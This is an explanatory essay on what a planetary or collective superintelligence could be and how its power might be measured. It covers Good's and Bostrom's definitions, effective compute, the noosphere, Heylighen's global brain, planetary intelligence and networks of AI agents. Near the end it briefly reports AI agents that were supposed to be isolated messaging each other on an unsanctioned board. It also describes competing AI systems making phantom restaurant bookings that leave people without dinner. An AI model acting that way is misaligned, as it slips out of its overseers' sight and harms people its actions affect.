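# Planetary-scale superintelligence: what a globally distributed intelligence would be and how its power could be measured

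## Superintelligence and the two questions a planetary one raises

Superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Most people who use the word picture a single machine or program, but some writers expect a worldwide system of many machines, perhaps with people among its parts. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who works on AI, described something of this kind in September 2026. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, he asked readers to imagine "some AI or massive cluster of AIs" that together would be smarter than all eight billion people combined, which he said would certainly count as superintelligence.

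Tegmark's description leaves two questions open. The first is what kind of thing he is describing, since he allows for one AI or a great many. The second is how much more intelligent it is than humanity as a whole, since he names no scale for adding up the intelligence of eight billion people and comparing the total with a machine's. People often argue about both questions at once, and the vocabulary below helps to distinguish them.

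### What counts as superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though usually dated 1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom widened the idea to any intellect, whether it runs on silicon or brain tissue, that greatly surpasses human cognition in virtually every domain of interest.

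Tegmark's definition of superintelligence is much more demanding than Good's, because it requires a system to surpass all people combined rather than the cleverest individual. A program could outperform every specialist in their own field and still, running as a single copy, do far less work than all the world's scientists together. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses a definition between these two, a system more capable than large organisations of people. A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, refers to outperforming "all humans", which could mean each person individually or everyone together.

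Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more modest target than superintelligence. It means a system about as capable as one human across most cognitive tasks. An agent is a system that takes in information and acts towards goals. A chatbot that answers one question hardly qualifies, but the same model does if someone gives it a faulty program and it runs tests and edits the code until the fault is fixed. Calling a system an agent doesn't imply that it has feelings. Good made this point, without using the term, in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he wrote that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive, whatever one thinks about its inner life.

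Estimates of how near superintelligence is vary. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* on 19 November that some experts thought it might come as soon as 2027. Three days later, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote, "Superintelligence is arriving," in a statement that appears in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. But Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute had told CBS News in September that AI systems were nowhere near the general capabilities of humans, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected even human-level skill across the board to take years, if not decades. Some of this disagreement may be about what the word means, since there is no agreed technical threshold for superintelligence, as Outlook India pointed out after Wang's statement.

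### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence: speed, collective and quality.

Speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical working copy of a brain in software, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his description of an emulation at 10,000 times human speed, which reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The thesis estimate is about right, since four hours at that speed amount to 40,000 hours of thought, or four and a half years without sleep. The outside world would seem to such a mind to have almost stopped. Bostrom has the emulation watch a friend's teacup fall for several hours, though that is too long for an ordinary drop. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one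 metre, which is an hour and a quarter for the emulation, and even three hours would need a drop of nearly six metres.

Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system (a definition repeated in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*). He illustrates this with MegaEarth, an imagined planet with today's communication technology and a million times today's population. If one person in every ten billion is a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at the same time, though none is cleverer than the real Newton was.

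700,000 Newtons might not do 700,000 times the work of one. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, one commenter objected that Europe in 1700 had fewer than 200 million people and had Newton anyway. The same commenter claimed that significant advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists had probably grown by about as much. The commenter blamed organisation, because a scientific community can absorb only so many discoveries, however many people make them. Another participant thought it more likely that earlier scientists had solved the easy problems. The commenter had not put the figures online, so they deserve little weight. But the disagreement matters for a collective of machines, because better organisation would remove a limit on absorbing discoveries but would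 not help with a shortage of easy problems.

Quality superintelligence is the hardest of the three to picture. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals. Chimpanzees live in groups, and people have trained some of them intensively, yet they do not acquire complex structured language or make human-like long-term plans. Even if a chimpanzee's mind ran 10,000 times faster, it presumably still could not do algebra. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above people as people are above chimpanzees, and it would solve problems that humans could not solve with any amount of extra time or any number of extra colleagues.

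Bostrom thought that any of the three could eventually build the other two, so indirectly they can all do the same things. What each can do directly, with the abilities it already has, differs from task to task.

### Counting computation

Speed and numbers both depend on computing power, which comes in quantities so large that people describe them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. By Bostrom's figures, electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons, a difference of seven orders of magnitude.

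The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 1,000 seconds performs 10^18 FLOP in total. Because the abbreviations look so alike, it is easy to confuse the speed of a machine with the total amount of arithmetic in a job.

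Programmers keep finding ways to do the same job with fewer FLOP, which a raw FLOP count doesn't capture. According to Genewein and colleagues, the number of FLOP needed to train a model to the level of AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition program from 2012, has since fallen about threefold per year. For anyone who wants that level of performance, a threefold saving is equivalent to having three times the hardware. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying computing power by the gains from better algorithms.

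Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth by multiplying three yearly factors:

- 1.5 for the computing power that a dollar buys
- 2.5 for the growth in spending on hardware
- 3 for more efficient algorithms

The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, or one order of magnitude per year. They call this rate conservative, and it is sensitive to its inputs. One estimate they cite puts the algorithmic factor at 6, which would make the product 22.5. After ten years, the totals reached at the two rates would differ by more than three orders of magnitude.

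At the rounded rate, ten years of growth multiply effective compute by 10^10, or ten billion. Where one copy of an AI system can run today, more copies could then run than there are people on Earth. On a chart with a linear scale, ten centimetres tall, the final year would reach the top, the year before it one centimetre, and the year before that one millimetre. The starting point would sit above the axis by about a tenth of the width of an atom. A reader could not tell from the chart whether anything happened in the first several years.

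A logarithmic scale solves this by giving equal distances to equal factors. Each year of tenfold growth now rises one centimetre, and a year of threefold growth would rise about half a centimetre. But such a chart also makes enormous differences look small, because the last centimetre contains nine-tenths of the decade's growth and is the same height as the others.

Effective compute measures what goes into a system, and Genewein and colleagues do not claim to know how much intelligence comes out. If each further gain in capability requires ten times as much compute as the one before, increasing effective compute by ten orders of magnitude would produce ten modest gains. If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, the same increase would multiply capability by ten billion. They consider both possible, along with anything in between.

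### The two questions, and why they get tangled

A planetary superintelligence could be one mind whose hardware is spread across several continents. It could also be many separate AI systems that cooperate, as a firm's employees do, or civilisation as a whole, including its people, institutions and machines. Tegmark's comparison is awkward for this last candidate, because the superintelligence would include the eight billion people it is supposed to outsmart.

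The line between one mind and many can also blur. In 1962, Good imagined that America and Russia would each build a machine, and that the two machines would hold a summit conference, perhaps over a satellite link, and decide to join into one. He guessed this would happen in 1978. He noted that machines, unlike human committees, would not have to communicate through slow speech. If their communication were tight enough, he thought it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. Bostrom likewise expected a collective to become a single unified intellect if its members became integrated enough.

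The question of how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence is has also become practical. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up. Anyone who signs such an agreement will need a way to tell when a system has gone up a step.

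The answer depends partly on what the system is, because a system can gain by having more parts, faster parts or better parts, and these gains do not convert into one another at a fixed rate. Suppose a project takes one person 100 days, of which 90 are work that can be divided freely among helpers and ten are steps that must be done in sequence. A thousand people would need a little over ten days, even with no time lost to coordination, because the sequential steps still take ten days. One person who thinks and works a thousand times faster would need about two and a half hours. Both arrangements have a thousand times the original capacity, but the thousand people finish only about ten times sooner than the original person. Neither arrangement could finish a project that required an idea no human could have.

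*Superintelligence 5* goes further and suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well. It raises one possible exception, a group's variety of knowledge and approaches, but partly withdraws it because a single fast system could try varied approaches in turn. This seems mostly right for minds in the abstract, but hardware complicates it. Good expected computer components to pulse about a million times faster than the brain's, yet still thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many operations going on at once. So even a single fast mind may consist of a vast number of parts, and its designers would have to worry about how those parts communicate.

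Gains in quality from better parts are the hardest to measure. We can time a mind to show that it runs ten times faster, or count a collective's members to show that it is ten times larger. But *Superintelligence 5* concedes that it is not obvious how to multiply the quality of an intelligence by a particular factor. When Wang wrote in November of superintelligence "1000x smarter" than humans, he could have meant a thousandfold gain in speed, in numbers or in quality.

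## The planet as a thinking system

The idea of a worldwide intelligence is older than the electronic computer, and in its older form people are among the parts. Some versions also take in the oceans, the forests and the microbes. (Systems made mainly of AI agents, such as the philosopher Susan Schneider's "megasystems", are a more recent idea.)

In the 1920s the French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky developed the idea of a noosphere, a layer of thought around the Earth, named from the Greek word for mind. The novelist H. G. Wells described a World Brain in 1938. Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, has worked on a theory of a global brain since the 1990s. In 2022 the astrophysicist Adam Frank and the astrobiologists David Grinspoon and Sara Walker proposed a definition of planetary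 intelligence.

| Version | Parts | What joins them | What the whole does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noosphere | Human minds and, for Vernadsky, the matter they rework | Trade, communication and shared thought | Becomes a super-consciousness (Teilhard) or reshapes the biosphere (Vernadsky) |
| World Brain | Documents and the people who index them | A common index | Gives everyone the same store of knowledge |
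| Global brain | All people and their information technology | Links and traces that grow stronger with use | Solves problems too complex for one person |
| Planetary intelligence | Life, technology, air, water and rock | Worldwide feedback loops | Keeps the planet fit for life and civilisation |

### The noosphere and the World Brain

Vernadsky came to the idea of the noosphere through geology. In *Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?*, Moynihan traces Vernadsky's interest to an 1889 report in *Nature* that put a locust swarm over the Red Sea at 24 trillion insects and 43 billion tons. Those figures would make each locust weigh nearly two kilograms, so at least one is wrong. Vernadsky thought of the swarm as a moving rock formation with its own energy, and he set out to show how much of the Earth's matter living things produce. He expected human intelligence to reorganise the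 biosphere as radically as life had reorganised the rocks, and he cited synthetic chemicals and artificially created species as evidence that this had begun.

Teilhard's noosphere was spiritual. Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* summarises Teilhard's "law of complexity-consciousness", which holds that evolution connects ever more components and consciousness rises with the number of connections. On this view, the human brain is the most conscious product of biology so far. Teilhard expected the worldwide network of thought to go further and become, functionally, "a single vast grain of thought".

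Both men believed that nothing could stop this. In the 1920s Vernadsky had worried that atomic energy might lead to self-destruction, but in 1943, in the middle of a world war, he dismissed fears of extinction. He argued that the noosphere continued life's long progress from the amoeba to human society, which the accidents of history could not disturb. This argument is weak because every species about to die out also has an unbroken line of surviving ancestors. It is also hard to see what Vernadsky would have accepted as evidence against the noosphere if a world war did not count.

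Wells wanted something more modest, a permanent world encyclopaedia. A large staff would index all human knowledge and keep it up to date, and he speculated about using microfilm and the telephone to store and send it. He hoped that a common understanding of the world would bring peace. Heylighen thinks Wikipedia comes close to this "world memory" but considers it far from an active, autonomous brain. An encyclopaedia has no goals and does not act on its own. Sharing one also does not settle disputes between people who agree on the facts but want different things.

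### How Heylighen's global brain works

Heylighen's definition of the global brain covers everyone on the planet and the information and communication technologies that connect them. He published it with Marta Lenartowicz in 2016, and PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain* (2019) quotes it. He regards these people and technologies together as a superorganism, an organism made up of organisms, with the internet as its nervous system. No person, organisation or machine controls it, so he has to explain how billions of people could coordinate.

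Biologists use the word stigmergy for coordination through the traces that individuals leave in a shared environment. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen gives the example of an animal that flattens the grass as it crosses a field. Other animals follow the flattened strip because it is easier to walk on, and they flatten it further until there is a clear path that benefits them all. None of them needs to know that the others exist. Similarly, a few dozen Wikipedia editors in different countries may work on one article without exchanging a message, because each responds to the text the others left behind.

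Traces can also show which option is best. Ants leave scent on trails that have led them to food, so the good trails attract more ants and collect more scent. The brain seems to learn in a similar way, with successful use strengthening the connections between neurons. In 1996 Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen proposed rules that would make the web learn like this. If many readers go from page A through B to C, the rules strengthen both links and eventually add a direct link from A to C. Nobody had applied the rules to the whole web by 2007, but people were already doing something similar by hand whenever they linked straight to a page they had found useful. Google's PageRank algorithm uses such links to estimate how important each page is.

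To explain division of labour, *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) draws on a computer simulation by Brian Gaines in which small advantages grow. Someone who happens to live near fruit trees trades fruit for meat, gets more requests for fruit, becomes better at harvesting it and gets more requests still. The fruit seller then hunts less and depends on people who hunt.

Once there are specialists, problems have to reach the right ones. *Challenge Propagation* defines a challenge as anything that prompts an agent to act, whether a problem or an opportunity. People and devices pass challenges to one another along weighted links, and a link's weight rises whenever the agents benefit from a challenge that travelled along it. Suppose a farmer sends a photograph of a diseased leaf to two friends. One doesn't recognise the disease, but the other forwards the photograph to a plant pathologist,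 who identifies the fungus. Both links on the successful path gain weight, so the next photograph is more likely to go the same way. Eventually the farmer may write to the pathologist directly, even though no one has compiled a directory of experts.

A problem with this scheme is that the people who pass something on can benefit from it even when everyone else loses, as when a rumour wins its spreaders attention. Biologists who study cooperation worry about a similar problem with free riders, who profit from other people's efforts and contribute nothing. Bodies have elaborate controls against free-riding cells, and Heylighen accepts that humanity's lack of comparable controls is a good reason not to call it a superorganism yet.

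He offers two replies. The first, which he developed with the social scientist Donald Campbell, is that groups press their members to conform. A lone cheat faces a majority that follows the rules, and groups with more cooperative rules outcompete the others. The second is that knowledge, unlike food, doesn't run out when people share it, so contributors to the web lose little and may gain a reputation. The second reply works well for encyclopaedia articles but much less well for problems such as carbon emissions, where each country bears the cost of its own cuts and everyone shares the benefit.

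The philosopher of education Michael Peters raises a different objection in PESA Agora. He calls Heylighen's account incomplete because, he argues, whoever owns the internet's cables will govern the internet. He reports that undersea cables carry 99 per cent of internet data, and quotes an estimate that the number partly owned by Google, Facebook, Microsoft or Amazon had risen eightfold in five years. His conclusion may go too far, since cable owners do not decide what people send. But they can set prices and favour their own traffic, and a theory of self-organisation leaves out the influence this would give a few companies over the supposed nervous system.

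### Planetary intelligence and where Earth stands

Frank and colleagues define planetary intelligence as collective knowledge that operates on a planetary scale and feeds into the workings of the planet's linked systems, such as its atmosphere, oceans and living things. They use "knowledge" broadly, so the definition covers much more than people and their devices. By one definition they cite, cognition means acquiring, processing, storing and acting on information. Bacteria do all of this, since they sense chemicals, signal to one another and show simple forms of memory.

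They propose five properties that a planet with intelligence should have:

- **Emergence**: the whole behaves in ways that nobody could predict from its parts alone, and this behaviour affects the parts in turn.
- **Networks**: flows of information connect processes at every scale, from cells to the whole planet.
- **Semantic information**: some of that information means something to the system. Oxygen levels can rise and fall on a lifeless planet, but only where there is life can a change in oxygen act as a signal.
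- **Complex adaptive behaviour**: partly independent agents produce large-scale patterns, which then change how the agents behave.
- **Autopoiesis**, or self-production: the system makes and maintains the things it needs in order to continue.

A planet acquires these properties in stages. On a planet with an immature biosphere, such as Earth in the Archean eon, which ended about 2.5 billion years ago, life is too weakly connected to the air and rock to regulate them. In a mature biosphere, life and geology shape each other through feedback that may help keep conditions stable. An immature technosphere appears when a civilisation's technology starts to unintentionally push the planet into new states. In a mature technosphere, the civilisation deliberately adjusts its activity to sustain both itself and the biosphere.

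Frank and colleagues place today's Earth in the third stage, the immature technosphere. Civilisation has worldwide networks that carry meaningful information, but it fails on autopoiesis because it is changing the climate and so damaging the conditions it depends on. They therefore rank an immature technosphere below a mature biosphere, which makes the Earth of the dinosaurs a better example of planetary intelligence than today's Earth. For much the same reason, they reject energy use alone, the basis of the Kardashev scale of civilisations, as a measure of progress.

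The ratio γ measures the danger by comparing how fast the population grows with how fast the climate's natural processes respond. When γ is above 1, civilisation changes the climate faster than processes such as the weathering of rock can compensate. In one simulation that starts from the Earth of 1850, the crisis begins around the year 2800 and the population falls by half within three centuries. The model is far too simple to forecast dates, but it does show that civilisation would have to bring γ below 1. Doing so would pass one of the tests for a mature technosphere.

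In their view, the nearest thing to planetary intelligence so far is the international effort to stop CFCs, a family of industrial chemicals, from destroying the ozone layer. They call even this "nascent" because separate governments and individuals made the decisions. They also suggest that a benevolent dictator would not qualify, even if the planet did well, because the control would be local. By the same reasoning, an AI in a single building that managed the climate perfectly would presumably not qualify.

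Heylighen applies the same criterion of autopoiesis and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Global Superorganism* he argues that global society is the only social system that really is autopoietic, because people and their artefacts together produce more people and more artefacts. A country imports goods and ideas, but the world as a whole cannot. He allows for degrees of autopoiesis, and notes that society still depends on fossil fuels that plants made millions of years ago. The disagreement is mainly about whether self-production requires only that society make its own parts, as Heylighen holds, or that it also be able to go on doing so, as Frank and colleagues hold. The second standard seems better for judging intelligence, since a system could make all its own parts and still collapse.

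Evidence against intelligence in a biosphere without technology is harder to specify. Frank and colleagues accept that early microbes probably helped to trigger a global glaciation, which does not look like wise management. They also acknowledge that scientists still dispute how well life regulates the planet, and they call some of their examples highly speculative. If life turned out to destabilise planets about as often as it stabilises them, the case for an intelligent biosphere would be very weak.

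### What a planetary apparatus can know

Benjamin Bratton, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, puts less weight on self-maintenance and more on discovery. In *Planetary Sapience*, he describes satellites, cables and data centres as a sensory organ and cognitive layer that the Earth has only recently evolved. His main example of what they can do is climate science. A physicist can work out on paper that carbon dioxide traps heat, but finding out how much the whole planet has warmed takes many years of measurements from land, sea and orbit, and computers to combine them and compare them with models. Bratton therefore calls the knowledge of climate change an accomplishment of planetary-scale computation.

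One could object that a telescope also reveals things no unaided person could see, yet nobody thinks it is intelligent. Bratton would probably answer that he means people and machines together. He cites the 2016 Go match between the AI program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo played a move that experts said no human could have imagined, and Lee later found a surprising move of his own. Bratton believes the program's play led Lee to see the game differently. The example is reasonable support for the idea that people and machines can discover things jointly, but it does not show that there is a planetary thinker in addition to the scientists who read the results.

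Climate science meets Bratton's standard, but Frank and colleagues also require the knowledge to change how civilisation behaves. Bratton complains that planetary computation is mainly used commercially to predict what individuals will do next, and he wants to redirect it towards the planet's long-term ecological health. Moynihan calls humanity's reorganisation of the planet so far "planetary stupidity", though he considers it a colossal achievement that people are aware of the damage at all.

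### Does "brain" explain anything?

Resemblances between networks and brains are easy to find. In 1877 the German philosopher Ernst Kapp printed a cross-section of a telegraph cable beside a similar-looking one of a nerve fibre. A century later Peter Russell, who coined the phrase "global brain", and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress pointed out that the world would soon have about ten billion people, roughly the number of neurons a brain was then thought to contain. Mayer-Kress expected a new level of organisation to emerge once enough components communicated quickly enough. Heylighen rejects this analogy as coarse, and notes that later estimates put the number of neurons nearer 100 billion.

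Heylighen argues that the web resembles a brain in more than name, because both strengthen the connections that work. This shared rule explains how a network could improve without a planner. But ants follow the rule too, and Heylighen describes it as a version of evolution, which keeps what is useful and discards the rest. The rule therefore gives us no more reason to call the web a brain than to call it an ant colony.

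People have also drawn opposite conclusions from the analogy. Lionel Britton's 1930 play *Brain* depicts a vast artificial brain in the Sahara that does all the world's thinking, a prospect Britton welcomed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who admired Britton, objected that brains rule bodies autocratically, and asked whether hair and nails like being cut. Heylighen expects the global brain to bring more freedom and diversity, because modern biology treats organisms as decentralised. These conclusions must therefore depend mostly on assumptions other than the analogy itself.

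The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer thought society was an organism but denied that it had anything like a brain. He argued that a higher animal has one part specialised for feeling and thought, whereas consciousness in a society is spread among all its members. Heylighen replies that Spencer had no concept of a global information network, and that a function need not have an organ of its own. In his scheme, reporters and researchers act as society's senses, while governments, markets and voters share the work of deciding. Markets are his best example. When a product becomes scarce, its price rises and producers make more of it, which reduces the shortage, much as shivering corrects a fall in body temperature. This is a good explanation of how control can work without a controller, but it doesn't depend on comparing society to a brain.

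Heylighen defends the comparison more cautiously, arguing that we should ask how far it is useful to model society "as if" it were an organism, without insisting that it is one. On this view, the comparison is justified only if it helps people notice or predict things they would otherwise have missed.

### What would count against it

*The Global Superorganism* predicts, among other things, that "the coming decades" will bring a worldwide consensus about values and an automated network of tunnels carrying goods from warehouses to people's basements, as arteries carry blood. Almost twenty years later, vans still deliver goods and there is no sign of such a consensus. These failures are less informative than they could be, because Heylighen set no deadline and cities can lack tunnels for reasons unrelated to global brains, such as the cost of digging.

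His claim about acceleration is more precise. He borrows a model of world population by Andrey Korotayev and colleagues:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

Here N is the population, T is the productivity of technology, and a, b and c are constants. In the first equation, the population grows towards bT, the number of people that technology can support. In the second, technology improves faster when there are more people to invent things and more technology to build on. If the population stays close to its limit, N is about bT, and the second equation becomes dT/dt = bcT². Each doubling of T then takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Heylighen cites estimates that put the end of that time around 2040, give or take a decade or two, though he doesn't want to put much emphasis on the number. One extrapolation he lists, from 1960, has the population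 becoming infinite in 2026.

The model accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variation in world population between 500 BC and 1962. It fails after that because people began to have smaller families. Heylighen suggests that the growth has shifted from the number of people to "human potential", which includes their health and education. He could be right, but he admits that human potential is difficult to quantify, and he introduces it exactly where population stops fitting the model. He also suggests measuring technology through productivity indices, which would be a fairer test. Hyperbolic growth requires productivity to rise by a larger percentage each year, so several decades of steady or falling percentage growth would be strong evidence against it.

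The routing mechanism is testable too. If useful links gain weight, difficult questions should take fewer and fewer steps to reach people who can answer them. Heylighen conceded in 2007 that the web was still confusing, and that a valuable discovery posted there would probably be buried under less relevant material. Researchers could follow a sample of questions through the network, then repeat the exercise some years later to see whether the paths had shortened. Longer paths would count against his theory and shorter ones would support it, although a network can become much better at answering questions without becoming a single entity.

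## Superintelligence made of many AI systems

In Heylighen's global brain, people do most of the thinking and machines carry their messages. Several more recent writers expect AI systems to do much of the thinking too, and some expect superintelligence to appear first as a collective of such systems rather than as one very capable machine. Such a collective could form without anyone planning it, as companies connected products they had made for ordinary purposes.

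### The argument for a collective

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, describe a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that each fall short of a person's general ability but can together do everything a person can. Genewein and colleagues extend the idea from AGI to superintelligence. Combined, the argument runs like this:

1. No single AI system is good at everything people can do, but different systems are good at different things.
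2. Specialised systems are cheaper for most jobs than the most capable general one, so the market will produce a great many of them.
3. Common standards let these systems find one another, exchange messages and pass on work.
4. A network that sends each piece of work to the right system can do things that no member can do alone, and a varied enough network can do everything a person can.
5. A much larger network, whose members are each about as capable as a person, would outperform any human organisation.

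The claim about uneven skills was accurate in 2025, when models could reason at PhD level on hard problems but made embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. Tomašev and colleagues also report that most models had a time horizon of less than three hours on software tasks. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The best models have improved since then. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, put the time horizon of one of them at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). A model that can do more by itself gains less from joining a patchwork.

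The claim about cost is plausible for now, since a firm that wants to sort invoices has no reason to pay for a model that can also prove theorems. Tomašev and colleagues think specialists could stay slightly cheaper even if the best general models became cheap. But that slight saving might not cover the cost of finding a specialist, checking its work and connecting it to other systems. They accept that the network will remain sparse if these transaction costs stay high. Standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent may lower these costs by giving agents a common way to use tools and communicate.

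What a group of AI systems can do depends heavily on how far sending each task to the right member can make up for what the members lack. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. The first takes the request and asks the second to search for news and company filings. The third extracts the revenue figures, the fourth writes code to analyse the trend, and the first puts the results together.

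This example works because somebody in the group can do each step. It is less clear whether a group can solve a problem that needs an idea no member has. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained only on science from before Newton, and think it very unlikely that the model would reason its way to general relativity. They suggest that a collective might go far beyond human ability even if every individual AI had this limitation. Human societies offer a precedent, since they arrived at Newton's concepts over thousands of years, but their members could form new concepts from experience. The imagined model may lack that ability, so a million copies of it might lack it too.

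A patchwork AGI could also arrive without anyone noticing, because developers test their systems one at a time. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. A patchwork AGI might emerge gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better program for distributing work. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network that hired people for narrow jobs as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if AI agents set the goals and coordinated the work.

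### Services, societies and megasystems

The engineer Eric Drexler made a similar case several years earlier. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to picturing superintelligence as a mind that pursues goals. He described what AI developers produce as services that perform tasks for people. If developers, with increasing help from AI, kept adding services until every task was covered, the result would be as general as an AGI. He called this Comprehensive AI Services, and in EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) he explained that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in AGI. The services would include agents, but the system as a whole would not have to be one.

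Large language models complicate this view, because one model can translate a letter, write a program and summarise a contract. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler's later look back at the idea, still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. That description fits a product that combines a language model with a search engine and a calculator reasonably well, but it fits less well if the language model performs nearly all of the product's tasks.

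In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect a collective in which eight billion humans work with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions, in groups that form and dissolve many times a day. They call the usual picture of a single enormous mind "almost certainly wrong". An agent with a difficult task could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and merge the results.

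Much of their case is historical. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language and writing, came from new ways of connecting minds and left the individual brain much as it was. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy his accounts helped to run. But people could not redesign their brains, so they had few other ways to become more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI system's code and hardware can be changed quickly, so improvements to individual systems may matter much more than improvements to individual brains did for humans.

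Evans and colleagues also report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work through hard problems by simulating a debate among several points of view, which they call a "society of thought". The debates emerged even though developers had rewarded such models only for correct answers. When the researchers strengthened the conversational style, accuracy improved. This is good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but because the argument took place inside one model, it is also evidence that a single system can get some of the benefits of a group.

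Genewein and colleagues start from an easier position, because the members of their collective are already as capable as people. They describe organising the collective either as an economy in which agents trade or as a centralised organisation that would be impractical for humans. A human chief executive relies on layers of managers because nobody can listen to a million employees. If a million agents each sent a 1,000-word report, the reports would contain as much text as 10,000 long books. A system that read one book per second would finish in under three hours, while a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than seven years without sleep. The system would also have to notice when one report contradicted another it had read much earlier, which is harder than reading them.

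Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, is more worried about collectives that nobody plans. She calls a set of connected AI services a "megasystem". Some megasystems, such as Google's linked search, email, maps and translation, belong to one company. Hybrid ones could form when the services of rival companies interact, and no company or government would have authority over all the parts. Because one app can serve several networks at once, even specialists would find it difficult to tell where a megasystem ended.

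People are also part of her global brain. They supply data through their phones and social media accounts, and the system's responses change what they do next. Schneider thinks such a brain may already exist in an early form and is likely within five to ten years. It could exist without being superintelligent, because she only requires it to be "hyperintelligent", a category that includes what she calls savants. Savants are systems with some superhuman abilities and some serious defects, and she counts today's chatbots among them.

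Her evidence that AI systems will organise themselves is fairly thin. She cites a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which two teams of AI agents unexpectedly began to stockpile objects. The game shows that competition can produce surprising behaviour, but not that rival firms' services will merge. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board that July. This is closer to what she describes, though all those agents belonged to one company.

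### How a group can outperform its members

A group's simplest advantage is that it can try several approaches at once. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, give the example of stomach ulcers. For decades, researchers disagreed about whether excess acid or bacteria caused them. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and most researchers dropped the idea. A few continued to pursue it, and by 1984 there was strong evidence that it was correct. If everyone had dropped it after the 1954 study, millions of people might have gone on suffering from a treatable disease.

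Lu Hong and Scott Page proved in 2004 that, on a sufficiently difficult problem, a group of diverse problem solvers can be expected to outperform a group of the best individual ones. The best individuals tend to use similar methods and so get stuck in the same places, where someone with a different method can still make progress. The proof assumes that every member can recognise a better solution. This is realistic when the solution is a faster computer program, since anyone can time it, but less realistic when it is a theory about the causes of inflation.

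Specialisation also helps by freeing resources. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt. They describe a loop in which specialists use fewer resources to do their work, the group uses what is saved to support more members, and the larger group has room for narrower specialists. However, they say that specialisation among today's AI agents is often superficial. For example, developers may tell one copy of a general model to act as a programmer and another to act as a tester. Much of the gain then comes from the copies working at the same time. Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether this will change.

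Prices could coordinate AI agents much as they coordinate producers in Heylighen's account of markets. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can go wrong. In its imagined San Francisco of 2027, competing AI systems make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices because demand appears high. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables and hundreds of people cannot get dinner, even though each system has done what its owner wanted. Making all the systems more capable might make things worse, because they would exploit one another's habits faster.

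A group of AI systems can also copy what one member has learned, which no human group can do. Training another surgeon takes years, but a company can duplicate an AI agent, memories included, as soon as it has a free computer. Identical copies can also learn together, so a thousand of them could each gain a thousand days of experience in one day. Each copy handles different cases and calculates how its internal settings should change, and then all of them adopt the average of those changes.

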